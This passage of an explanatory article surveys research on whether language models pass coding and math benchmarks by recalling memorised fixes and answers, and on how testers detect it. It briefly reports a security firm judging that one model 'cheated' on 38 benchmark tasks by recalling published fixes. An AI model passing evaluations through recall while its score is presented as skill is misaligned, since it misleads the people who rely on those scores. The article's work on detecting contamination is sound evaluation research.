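Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The fix deleted these lines, so they were already in the project's files before the fix was made. This shows that the model had memorized the old file, but it is weaker evidence that the model had memorized the fix.

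GPT-5.2 recalled a crucial new condition in Django's login code exactly but put it in the wrong place. If the username is missing, Django looks for it under another field name, such as email. The reference fix ends the login attempt only after that search, but GPT-5.2's version ends it before, which would introduce a new bug by rejecting people who log in this way.

### Revealing the report piece by piece

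In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such knowledge is. Experts divided each SWE-bench Verified report into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The researchers gave the model the task's identifier and a few pieces, then added more each round. The model had no access to the repository, the fix or the tests.

After each round, the experts looked for correct information that had not appeared in the prompt, and graded it on four levels:

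- nothing specific to the task
- the names of affected files or functions
- the logic of the repair
- actual lines from the fix, or details of the tests.

For every model, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the top level.

The 18% is the more informative figure. A model that knows Django well can often name the right file from a description of the fault, as an experienced Django developer could, and may also recognize what kind of repair is needed. Even the top level may include some short fixes that a model could work out from the report. Running the same procedure on tasks newer than the models would have shown how often they could infer such details.

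### Disguising the repository

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how the tasks looked without changing what the software did. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fault. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
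|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | not tested | 42.3 |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest evidence of leakage.

Rewording the report made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on its exact text. Changing the names caused most of the drop in performance. But names also carry meaning, so the new ones could mislead a model that had never seen Django. A programmer can tell from `QuerySet` that the code handles database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting.

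To test whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that familiarity matters, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A similar drop here would have been only four or five tasks, a difference that random variation could have masked.

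The disguise also stops a model from using its general knowledge of a codebase, as well as its memories of particular fixes. In one Django task, the model needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same fix both times. Knowing where to find things in Django's code had saved it a long search. That knowledge would help with any Django bug, including one that nobody has fixed yet. Across the two models whose behaviour Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were used to explore the repository, which included finding and reading code and running parts of it to see how it behaved.

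### Removing fixes that were already public

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) identified tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen in training, removed them and recalculated the scores. Comparing a model's fix with the reference fix would not have been enough to identify these tasks, because a model can work out the same code from the bug report, or recall an idea and express it differently.

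Their method first tests whether the model has trained on the repository. It gives the model the beginnings of code fragments that recur in the project and checks whether the model supplies a rare word that comes next. If the chance of a correct word without such training is P₀, the probability of at least k correct words in n attempts is

p = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts from n. With P₀ = 0.08, a model should get about four words right in 50 attempts. Getting ten or more right would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

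The next stage checks, without using the model, whether the fix was still in the repository on the model's training cutoff date. It compares the code and, if necessary, runs the task's tests. On three open models with known training data, the full method separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of about 0.9.

Every closed model that Wu and colleagues analysed appeared to have been trained on all the repositories, so the choice of which tasks to remove depended entirely on the project's history. The method identifies fixes that were probably in a model's training data, whether or not the model can reproduce them.

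The remaining tasks are also harder on average. For Doubao-Seed, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining tasks but 8% of the full benchmark. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting the remaining tasks so that each task length counts as much as it does in the full benchmark.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, reweighted |
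|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop was 42.5% of the original score for GPT-4 but only 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, and conclude that newer models generalise better. After the correction, most of GPT-4's drop remains, but Doubao-Seed's falls from 4.1 percentage points to 1.2. Claude 4's score still drops by about 3 points and GPT-5's by about 4. The remaining tasks may still be harder in ways that the time estimates don't capture.

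The paper's most striking claim is that the ten leading submissions lost 20% to 29% of their original success rates on the one-to-four-hour tasks. One Claude 4 system went from solving 14 of 42 tasks to solving 6 of 25. At its original rate, it would have solved about eight of the 25, so the drop is two or three tasks. Seven of the ten submissions used Claude 4 models, so the ten results are not independent confirmations of the pattern.

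The method could also underestimate contamination. It keeps a task if the maintainers had rewritten or removed its fix by the cutoff date, although older copies may have been in the training data. About 3% of SWE-bench Verified fixes were in one large public corpus only as older copies. The method also ignores prose, including release notes like those GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled in the `edit_only` case.

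### Anthropic's memorisation auditor

In April 2026, Anthropic published the strongest evidence that recent gains do not come mainly from recall. Its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation and tested whether memorisation could explain the lead.

A Claude auditor compared every attempted fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised the reference. Distinctive comments raised the estimate, as did copied code that could reasonably have been written another way. The auditor was told to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program looked for long comments copied from the reference.

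Any cutoff would be arbitrary, so Anthropic tried the whole range, a procedure called a threshold sweep. At each threshold, it removed a task for all models if any attempt by any of them looked suspicious, then recalculated every model's score on the remaining tasks. If the highest estimates for five tasks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps the first three tasks and a threshold of 0.2 keeps only the first.

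Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, though the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks remained. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, its lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model also improved on internal tests that did not appear in any training corpus.

As the sweep added flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. This was suspicious because it meant the flagged tasks were harder for the older models, but Mythos Preview solved them about as often as the rest. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the difficult ones.

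Sweeping the threshold protects against a bad choice of threshold but doesn't correct inaccurate scores. For example, a new model might solve 90 of 100 tasks and an older one 70. If 20 of the new model's passes come from remembered ideas expressed in new code, and the auditor rates each of them 0.1, every threshold from 0.1 upwards keeps them. The lead then looks robust although it comes entirely from recall. The same could happen if a model remembers only which function to change.

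The sweep is also more direct evidence of one model's lead over another than of a model's score. Anthropic similarly said that the improvement in its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, held without the flagged tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic didn't identify those tasks, which makes the score hard to compare with the scores of other companies' models.

In an outside test, the security company Endor Labs judged that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of the 200 tasks in the company's benchmark, almost always by recalling published fixes. That figure depends on how reliably the reviewers could tell recall from independent work, which is difficult when a bug has only one sensible fix.

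### A change of benchmarks

In its later system cards, Anthropic mostly changed which benchmarks it reported, not the detection method. In June 2026, it referred readers back to the April analysis. In July, it left SWE-bench Verified out of its summary table, and by September it had dropped the benchmark from its list of coding evaluations.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, because contamination seemed rarer and no model had reproduced a complete reference fix. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder reports one example in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Faults like this reward a model that remembers the original code, even if contamination is less common.

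Anthropic also added DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its 113 long tasks from scratch to avoid contamination. The scores below are percentages from Anthropic's July card.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2 | 68.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 72.7 |

Opus 5 scores about 10 points higher than Opus 4.8 on both SWE-bench Pro and the benchmark of new tasks. If recall had produced most of the improvement on SWE-bench Pro, the gap should have been much smaller on the new tasks. The similar gaps support Anthropic's view that recall does not explain most of the gains between its own models.

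Comparisons between companies are less stable. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 points behind Opus 5 on SWE-bench Pro but about 4 points ahead on DeepSWE. The Claude models may recall more of the older tasks, or they may be better at guessing what faulty tests require. The two benchmarks may also favour different skills.

### From a stored fix to a passing one

A model can fail a task even when its training data included the fix. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, although the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these tasks, the models changed the wrong part of the code. One Django bug needed a single new line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the model edited a different function in the database code.

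A model may also work out a fix for itself even though it has memorised one. Anthropic describes an attempt in which Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the reference fix, reproducing its helper functions exactly. An auditor seeing only the final code would find strong signs of memorisation, even though the model had apparently already solved the problem itself.

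A model's ability to recite a fix therefore doesn't prove that it passed a particular task by recall. The case for recall is strongest when the tests require an arbitrary detail that neither the report nor the repository supplies, such as the function name in the diagram task. When the tests accept any correct solution, a model that can recite the reference fix may still have worked out the answer from the code it was given.

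## How to test whether a correct answer came from a general method

A model that can recite a solution may still have worked out its answer, so a tester needs to try the model on a variation where the stored solution no longer helps. The problem about the divisors of 2025 is a good first choice because changing one number gives a new answer that is easy to check by hand.

### The divisors of 675

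If 675 replaces 2025, 3,392 of the 4,096 subsets qualify, so the probability is 53/64 and the answer is 117, as the opening section showed.

If the model gives 117, it probably used a method, because text about the divisors of 2025 would not supply that number. If it gives 237, it has made an original-answer error. Repeating Claude Opus 4.5's mistake of subtracting the empty set twice would give 3,391/4,096, which is in lowest terms, and so an answer of 3,391 + 4,096 = 7,487. An answer checker marks both 237 and 7,487 wrong, but 7,487 comes from a sound method with one faulty step.

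The written steps can provide further evidence. If the model reaches 3,391/4,096 but still answers 117, it contradicts its own working, as it did in the original transcript. It is unlikely to have memorized 117, so it probably calculated that answer silently. That would make silent calculation a more plausible explanation for the original 237 as well.

### A family of variants

A model's answer to a single variant is weak evidence of whether it has a general method. It may make a mistake despite using the right method, or answer correctly without the method because it has seen that variant before. Asking the same question many times reduces the effect of occasional mistakes but doesn't rule out earlier exposure. Several variants that differ in what they require make a better test.

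| Number in the problem | Factorisation | Answer | What the variant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 | 3^3 × 5^2 | 117 | One new exponent |
| 6,075 | 3^5 × 5^2 | 477 | A larger count |
| 3,375 | 3^3 × 5^3 | 241 | Two new exponents |
| 400 | 2^4 × 5^2 | 237 | A new number with the old answer |
| 2,024 | 2^3 × 11 × 23 | 15,825 | A third prime, so seven correction terms |

The answer depends only on the exponents, so 400 gives 237 again. A tester who used only that variant would count recall as success. The variant is still useful as a control, since a model that fails on it must be failing for some reason other than repeating the answer to the original problem.

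A model could solve the first three variants by changing the exponents in a stored solution. That would not work for 2,024, so a correct answer there is better evidence of a general method.

Correct answers to several variants are stronger evidence of a general method than one correct answer. Suppose a model with a general method solves each variant 80% of the time, and a model without one succeeds 10% of the time by luck. One correct answer is eight times as likely from the model with the method. If the results are independent, six correct answers out of eight are about 13,000 times as likely, because (0.8/0.1)^6 × (0.2/0.9)^2 ≈ 13,000. However, results on variants of one problem are rarely independent.

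### Statistics for 100 pairs

To judge a whole benchmark, a tester needs variants of many problems. In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, each with one variant, the model attempts every original and variant once, under the same conditions.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 62 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 80% on the originals to 66% on the variants. To check whether chance could explain this, McNemar's test uses only the 22 pairs in which the two results differ. If the changes made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer in favour of the variant is

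(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315)/2^22 = 9,109/4,194,304 ≈ 0.0022.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 5 to 23 percentage points, so the test shows a drop but measures its size imprecisely.

Comparing a model's accuracy on original problems and their variants is valid only if the tester chose the problems without looking at the model's answers. If the tester keeps only the originals that the model got right on a first attempt, some of those correct answers will have been lucky, and accuracy will fall even on variants that are no harder.

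A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause of the drop, but the wrong answers can help. The model in this example failed 34 variants. If 12 of its wrong answers match the answers to the original problems, recall is a serious possibility. Some matches will be coincidences, and the tester can estimate how many by giving the same variants to a model that finished training before the originals appeared. If 2 of that model's 34 errors also match, coincidence explains only a few of the 12.

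The share of errors that repeat the original problem's answer tends to understate the role of memory, because it leaves out cases where the model applies a remembered method and gets a new wrong answer, as in *MATH-Perturb*.

### Variants from the same template

Testers often create many variants with little work by filling different numbers into a template. If the 100 pairs above came from only 20 original problems, with five variants each, all 18 losses might come from four problems and all four gains from one. A fair test would then compare four problems with losses against one with gains, and the p-value would rise from 0.004 to 0.375.

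The remedy is to count each original problem, with all its variants, as one piece of evidence. A tester can resample all the variants of a problem together when calculating a confidence interval, or write fewer variants of more problems.

Data in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) show how strong this grouping can be. The paper's benchmark, RV-Bench, has 230 templates, half from the MATH collection and half from mathematical programming exercises on the website LeetCode. Each template is a short program that picks random numbers, calculates the answer and writes the question. The researchers produced five variants from each template and tried to keep them as difficult as the original.

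The table gives results for the MATH half in per cent. The last column shows how often a model would get all five variants right if its errors were spread evenly and independently over the variants.

| Model | Original right | Variants right | All five variants right | All five, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 85.2 | 67.8 |
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 67.8 |
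| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 87.8 | 72.7 | 51.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 2.2 |

Every model got whole groups right far more often than it would have if its errors were independent. A model tends to do well or badly on a template regardless of the numbers in it. One would expect this if models have a procedure for some kinds of problem but not others.

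Hong and colleagues also counted the templates on which a model solved the original problem but at most one of its five variants. These are the best candidates for recall. Seven of the 33 models had exactly seven such templates among the 115 from MATH. The identical count is odd because these models' accuracy on the variants ranged from 59% for Gemma 2 27B to 93% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. If the seven templates were the same for each model, the templates themselves may be faulty. The scoring required an exact text match, and some reference answers were decimals rounded to two places, so a correct fraction could have counted as wrong.

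The LeetCode half gives another reason for caution. The researchers rewrote LeetCode programming exercises as mathematics questions because models were unlikely to have seen them in that form. Yet DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 7.8 points between the LeetCode originals and their variants, slightly more than the 7.5 points it lost on MATH. Either the models could recall the LeetCode originals after all, perhaps from the worked examples on the site, or something other than recall makes the variants harder.

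### Difficulty and ambiguity

Matching difficulty by eye is unreliable, since a small change can make the arithmetic much longer. One solution is to compare a model trained entirely before the originals were published with a newer one. Suppose the older model scores 5 points lower on the variants than on the originals. That drop can't come from memory of the originals. If the newer model drops 14 points, recall could account for about 9 of them. The two models should have similar accuracy on the originals, because a model that already fails most of them can't drop much further.

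People can provide a similar baseline, as they did in *The Riddle Riddle*. For competition mathematics, such a baseline would be expensive because the participants would need enough training to solve the problems and no memory of the originals.

Testers also need to check the variants for ambiguity before they run the model. At least two people should solve each variant without seeing the reference answer, and testers should repair or drop any variant on which the solvers disagree. The original problems need the same check, or the comparison will favour whichever set was reviewed more carefully. In the repeat of the GSM-Symbolic experiment, the drop in accuracy disappeared after such a check.

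If recall causes a drop, it should be larger for problems whose text the model has memorized. Partial prompts, which test whether a model can finish a question from its opening words, can identify some of these problems. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried another method on 513 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to restore the hidden text.

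Asking a model to restore a missing wrong option is a clever test, since solving the problem seldom reveals that option's exact wording. The six models restored it exactly 14.2% of the time on average. However, the study's main figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, also counts partial matches and single missing words that a model might infer from the rest of the sentence. The results for DeepSeek-R1 also look faulty. It scored only 29.2% on a set of ordinary questions where the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 52.9%, so the software may have misread DeepSeek-R1's answers.

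### Reversing the problem

A variant can also turn the old answer into part of the question. If the number in the divisor problem is 3^k × 5^2, with k at least 1, the formula from the opening section gives

m + n = 15 × 2^k − 3.

In a reversed problem, the model is given m + n = 237 and has to work back to k. Then 15 × 2^k = 240, so the answer is k = 4, and repeating 237 no longer helps.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, automated this kind of change:

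1. A program hides one number in the original problem and adds the original answer as a known fact.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites the text as a natural question about the hidden number.
3. Gemini 3 Flash then tries to solve the new question, and rejects it if the answer is not unique or appears in the text.
4. The program keeps the question only if Gemini's solution matches the hidden number.

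The researchers tested 20 open models on original and reversed questions from six benchmarks, with ten attempts at each question. Scores did not generally drop on the reversed questions. DeepSeek-R1-32B's score fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% on MATH-500.

A model's total score can stay about the same even when the set of problems it solves changes a lot. On MATH-500, several models failed altered versions of some problems they had solved in the original form and solved altered versions of others they had failed, so a tester should report all four cells of the paired table. The new failures overlapped more between models from the same family, such as two Qwen models, than between models from different families. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shared training data may contribute, though related models may simply have the same weaknesses.

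Reversing a problem can change its difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.6% on the AIME 2025 originals and 36.8% on their reversed versions, and 14 of the 20 models improved. The researchers suggest that the small number of questions and low starting scores may explain the gains. But with ten attempts per question, such noise would not normally produce a 32-point gain, and many of the hidden numbers may have been easy to guess or infer.

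Across all models, 2.9% of answers to the reversed MATH-500 problems repeated the original answer, compared with 0.4% for AIME 2025. The difference is consistent with greater exposure to the older benchmark. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet could not be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression equals 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem.

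This closely resembles the divisor transcript, but a simpler explanation than memory is that the model copied 20 from the question, since a reversed problem contains the original answer. The same objection applies to a cruder version of the method, which leaves the original question in the prompt and adds a second question about the hidden number. Models repeated the original answer 5.7% of the time with that version, perhaps because they were answering the wrong question. With the rewritten problems from GSM8K, the rate was 1.4%, lower than the 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, which doesn't state the original answer.

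Recall can also help with a reversed problem. A model that remembers that the problem about 2025 has the answer 237 can recall 2025 from 237, factorise it as 3^4 × 5^2 and answer 4. More generally, the original problem contains the hidden number, so a model that has memorised the text can supply the number without any algebra. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence about memorisation suggestive because they had no access to most models' training data.

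Reversed problems can also serve as training data. In one study, reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K problems and their reversed versions gave better results than training on two copies of each original in 17 of 24 comparisons, mostly by small margins. However, a developer who trains a model on such problems can no longer use them to test it on unfamiliar ones.

### Redefining arithmetic

Another design makes recall actively harmful by changing what the symbols mean. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, took single calculations from GSM8K solutions and applied one of nine rules. Take 123 + 10, which is normally 133:

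- If the plus sign means multiplication, the answer is 1,230.
- If every result increases by 5, it is 138.
- If the digits of every number run backwards, the sum becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223.

The researchers either stated the rule or left the model to infer it from solved examples. A program generates new questions for each test, so nobody can publish the answers in advance. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

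| Solved examples in the prompt | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 83.7 |
| 512 | 87.2 | 96.4 |

A prompt with neither a rule nor examples doesn't show what has changed. A model still scores about 20% on such prompts because the ordinary answer sometimes remains correct. For instance, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52 again. If GPT-5 solved all of these cases when given the rule, its 83.7% score means it solved about 80% of the questions where the rule changed the answer.

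With few examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B often wrongly gave the answer from ordinary arithmetic. As the number of examples grew, it did this less and more often tried to apply the new rule but failed. It still used ordinary arithmetic for some rules, such as swapping two digits, even after 512 examples.

O'Brien and colleagues interpret the ordinary answers as memorised knowledge. But a model that calculates 123 + 10 = 133 may be using a general method for addition where the prompt has replaced it. Failure on this test shows that a habit is hard to override, not that the model recalled the answer to a particular problem. The researchers also did not test people, who might find backwards digits confusing too.

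In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole GSM8K word problems. They kept each story but redefined the four arithmetic operators in the prompt. For example, a + b might mean 2a − b, so 3 + 4 equals 2. A model can still use the structure of a stored solution, but the stored answer is wrong.

Four small models averaged only 24% on these problems after training on written solutions. That score is too low to show whether the models relied on recall, because the unfamiliar operators also make the calculations harder. The test would be more informative with a strong model that reliably follows the new definitions, because the tester could then check whether any of its few errors match the original problems' answers.

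### Exams set after training

A model can't recall published solutions to an exam that didn't exist when it was trained. In May 2026, Anthropic described its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which included the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad also asks for written proofs, so a memorized final answer would earn little credit.

The date that matters is when the developer last added training data at any stage, including the training that follows pretraining.

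Problems on a new exam can have old near-duplicates, because competition writers reuse ideas and sometimes fit the current year into a familiar pattern. For example, a textbook could have asked the same question about the divisors of 144 decades before 2025. Since 144 = 2^4 × 3^2 has the same pair of exponents as 2025, the answer would also be 237. A model could then recall the correct answer to a problem written after its training ended, even if nobody leaked the problem.

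Testers can reduce the risk that a new exam repeats old problems by searching older material for problems with the same meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for programming benchmarks. They can also add variants of the new problems to the exam. If a model solves both a new problem and its variants, an old duplicate of one of them matters less.

Small exams also give imprecise scores. A model that solves 27 of 30 AIME problems scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A modest difference between a model's scores on this year's exam and last year's may reflect chance or a change in difficulty.

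### Problems that nobody had solved

Open research problems offer a stronger guarantee against recall, because no training text can contain a finished solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

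OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the related Euler equations, as the mathematician Terence Tao described that month. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes another November result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found while working with Claude.

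These proofs are in Lean, or have versions in a similar form, so a program can check every step. This is much stricter than checking only the final answer. A model might guess that a singularity is possible, but it cannot produce a long formal proof by guessing. It also could not have recalled the whole proof, because none existed, so recall of stored solutions cannot explain everything that current AI systems do in mathematics.

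They may still have relied heavily on remembered techniques. According to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), OpenAI's system mainly followed an approach that two Spanish researchers had developed. The mathematician Benjamin Antieau pointed out that others had worked on it for many years. Human mathematicians also build on published ideas, so this does not make the result a case of recall, but the system had less to invent.

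Buckmaster had announced related results with Alpöge 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Quanta Magazine reported. The two have questioned whether OpenAI drew on their work, which OpenAI denies. If the system had received unpublished steps from them, its proof would be weaker evidence that it solved the problem independently.

The proofs are also weak evidence of how a model answers an ordinary exam question. OpenAI used thousands of agents over four days, while a chatbot may answer an AIME problem in a few minutes. A model that can derive a result may still recall the answer if it has memorized it. Successes are more likely to receive attention than failures, although Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

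### Rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether language models could come up with new ideas in a field where no proof checker can confirm success (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a training technique that brought the same improvement as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper that introduced the method, and they could run experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time.

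GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it. Knowing the idea probably helped, but newer models may also be better researchers, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

This result shows that a model can do well on familiar research tasks and still do poorly at inventing a method. However, the experiment had only one target, and Owen and Bye chose a human success for comparison. Most human attempts to improve a training method would presumably also fall short of a published one, so the experiment doesn't show that models depend on recall more than people do. It also doesn't conflict with the mathematical proofs, because research on training methods requires a model to choose experiments and interpret noisy results, whereas a formal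 proof either passes the checker or fails.

### Choosing a test

The table compares these tests with three that earlier sections described: partial prompts, step checking and suppressing units that a probe links to recall.

| Test | What it needs | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same method | Many originals, matched difficulty and an ambiguity audit | The model does not depend on the stored answer, though it may adapt a stored solution | Likely recall if the old answer returns; otherwise perhaps a slip |
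| Small edit, new method | Expert writers and a baseline from people or an older model | The model can notice the change and choose another method | A recalled method, a misreading or a harder problem |
| Reversed problem | A unique answer that the text does not reveal | The model can work backwards, unless it has stored the original text | Difficulty with the reversed task, or copying from the question |
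| Redefined arithmetic | Clear rules and a correction for answers that stay the same | The model can follow a rule that conflicts with habit | A strong habit or difficulty with the rule, but not necessarily recall |
| Exam set after training | The date of the last training data and a search for older duplicates | The model can solve these problems without the exam's published solutions | Limited ability on this exam; recall on older exams only if difficulty matches |
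| Open problem | A formal proof and a proof checker | The system found a proof that no training text contained | Very little, since most open problems defeat everyone |
| Unseen research method | A result newer than the training data and a budget for experiments | The model can reach a comparable advance without having read about it | A limit on invention, but not the source of ordinary correct answers |
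| Partial prompt | The exact text of the original | If the model restores the text, it has probably stored the question | The model may still have stored the answer or a paraphrase |
| Step checking | A reliable judge of each step | The working is valid, whether original or recalled | The written steps do not justify the answer |
| Suppressing flagged units | Access to the network's internal values | If the answer survives, the model did not need those units | The answer needed those units, for recall or for calculation |
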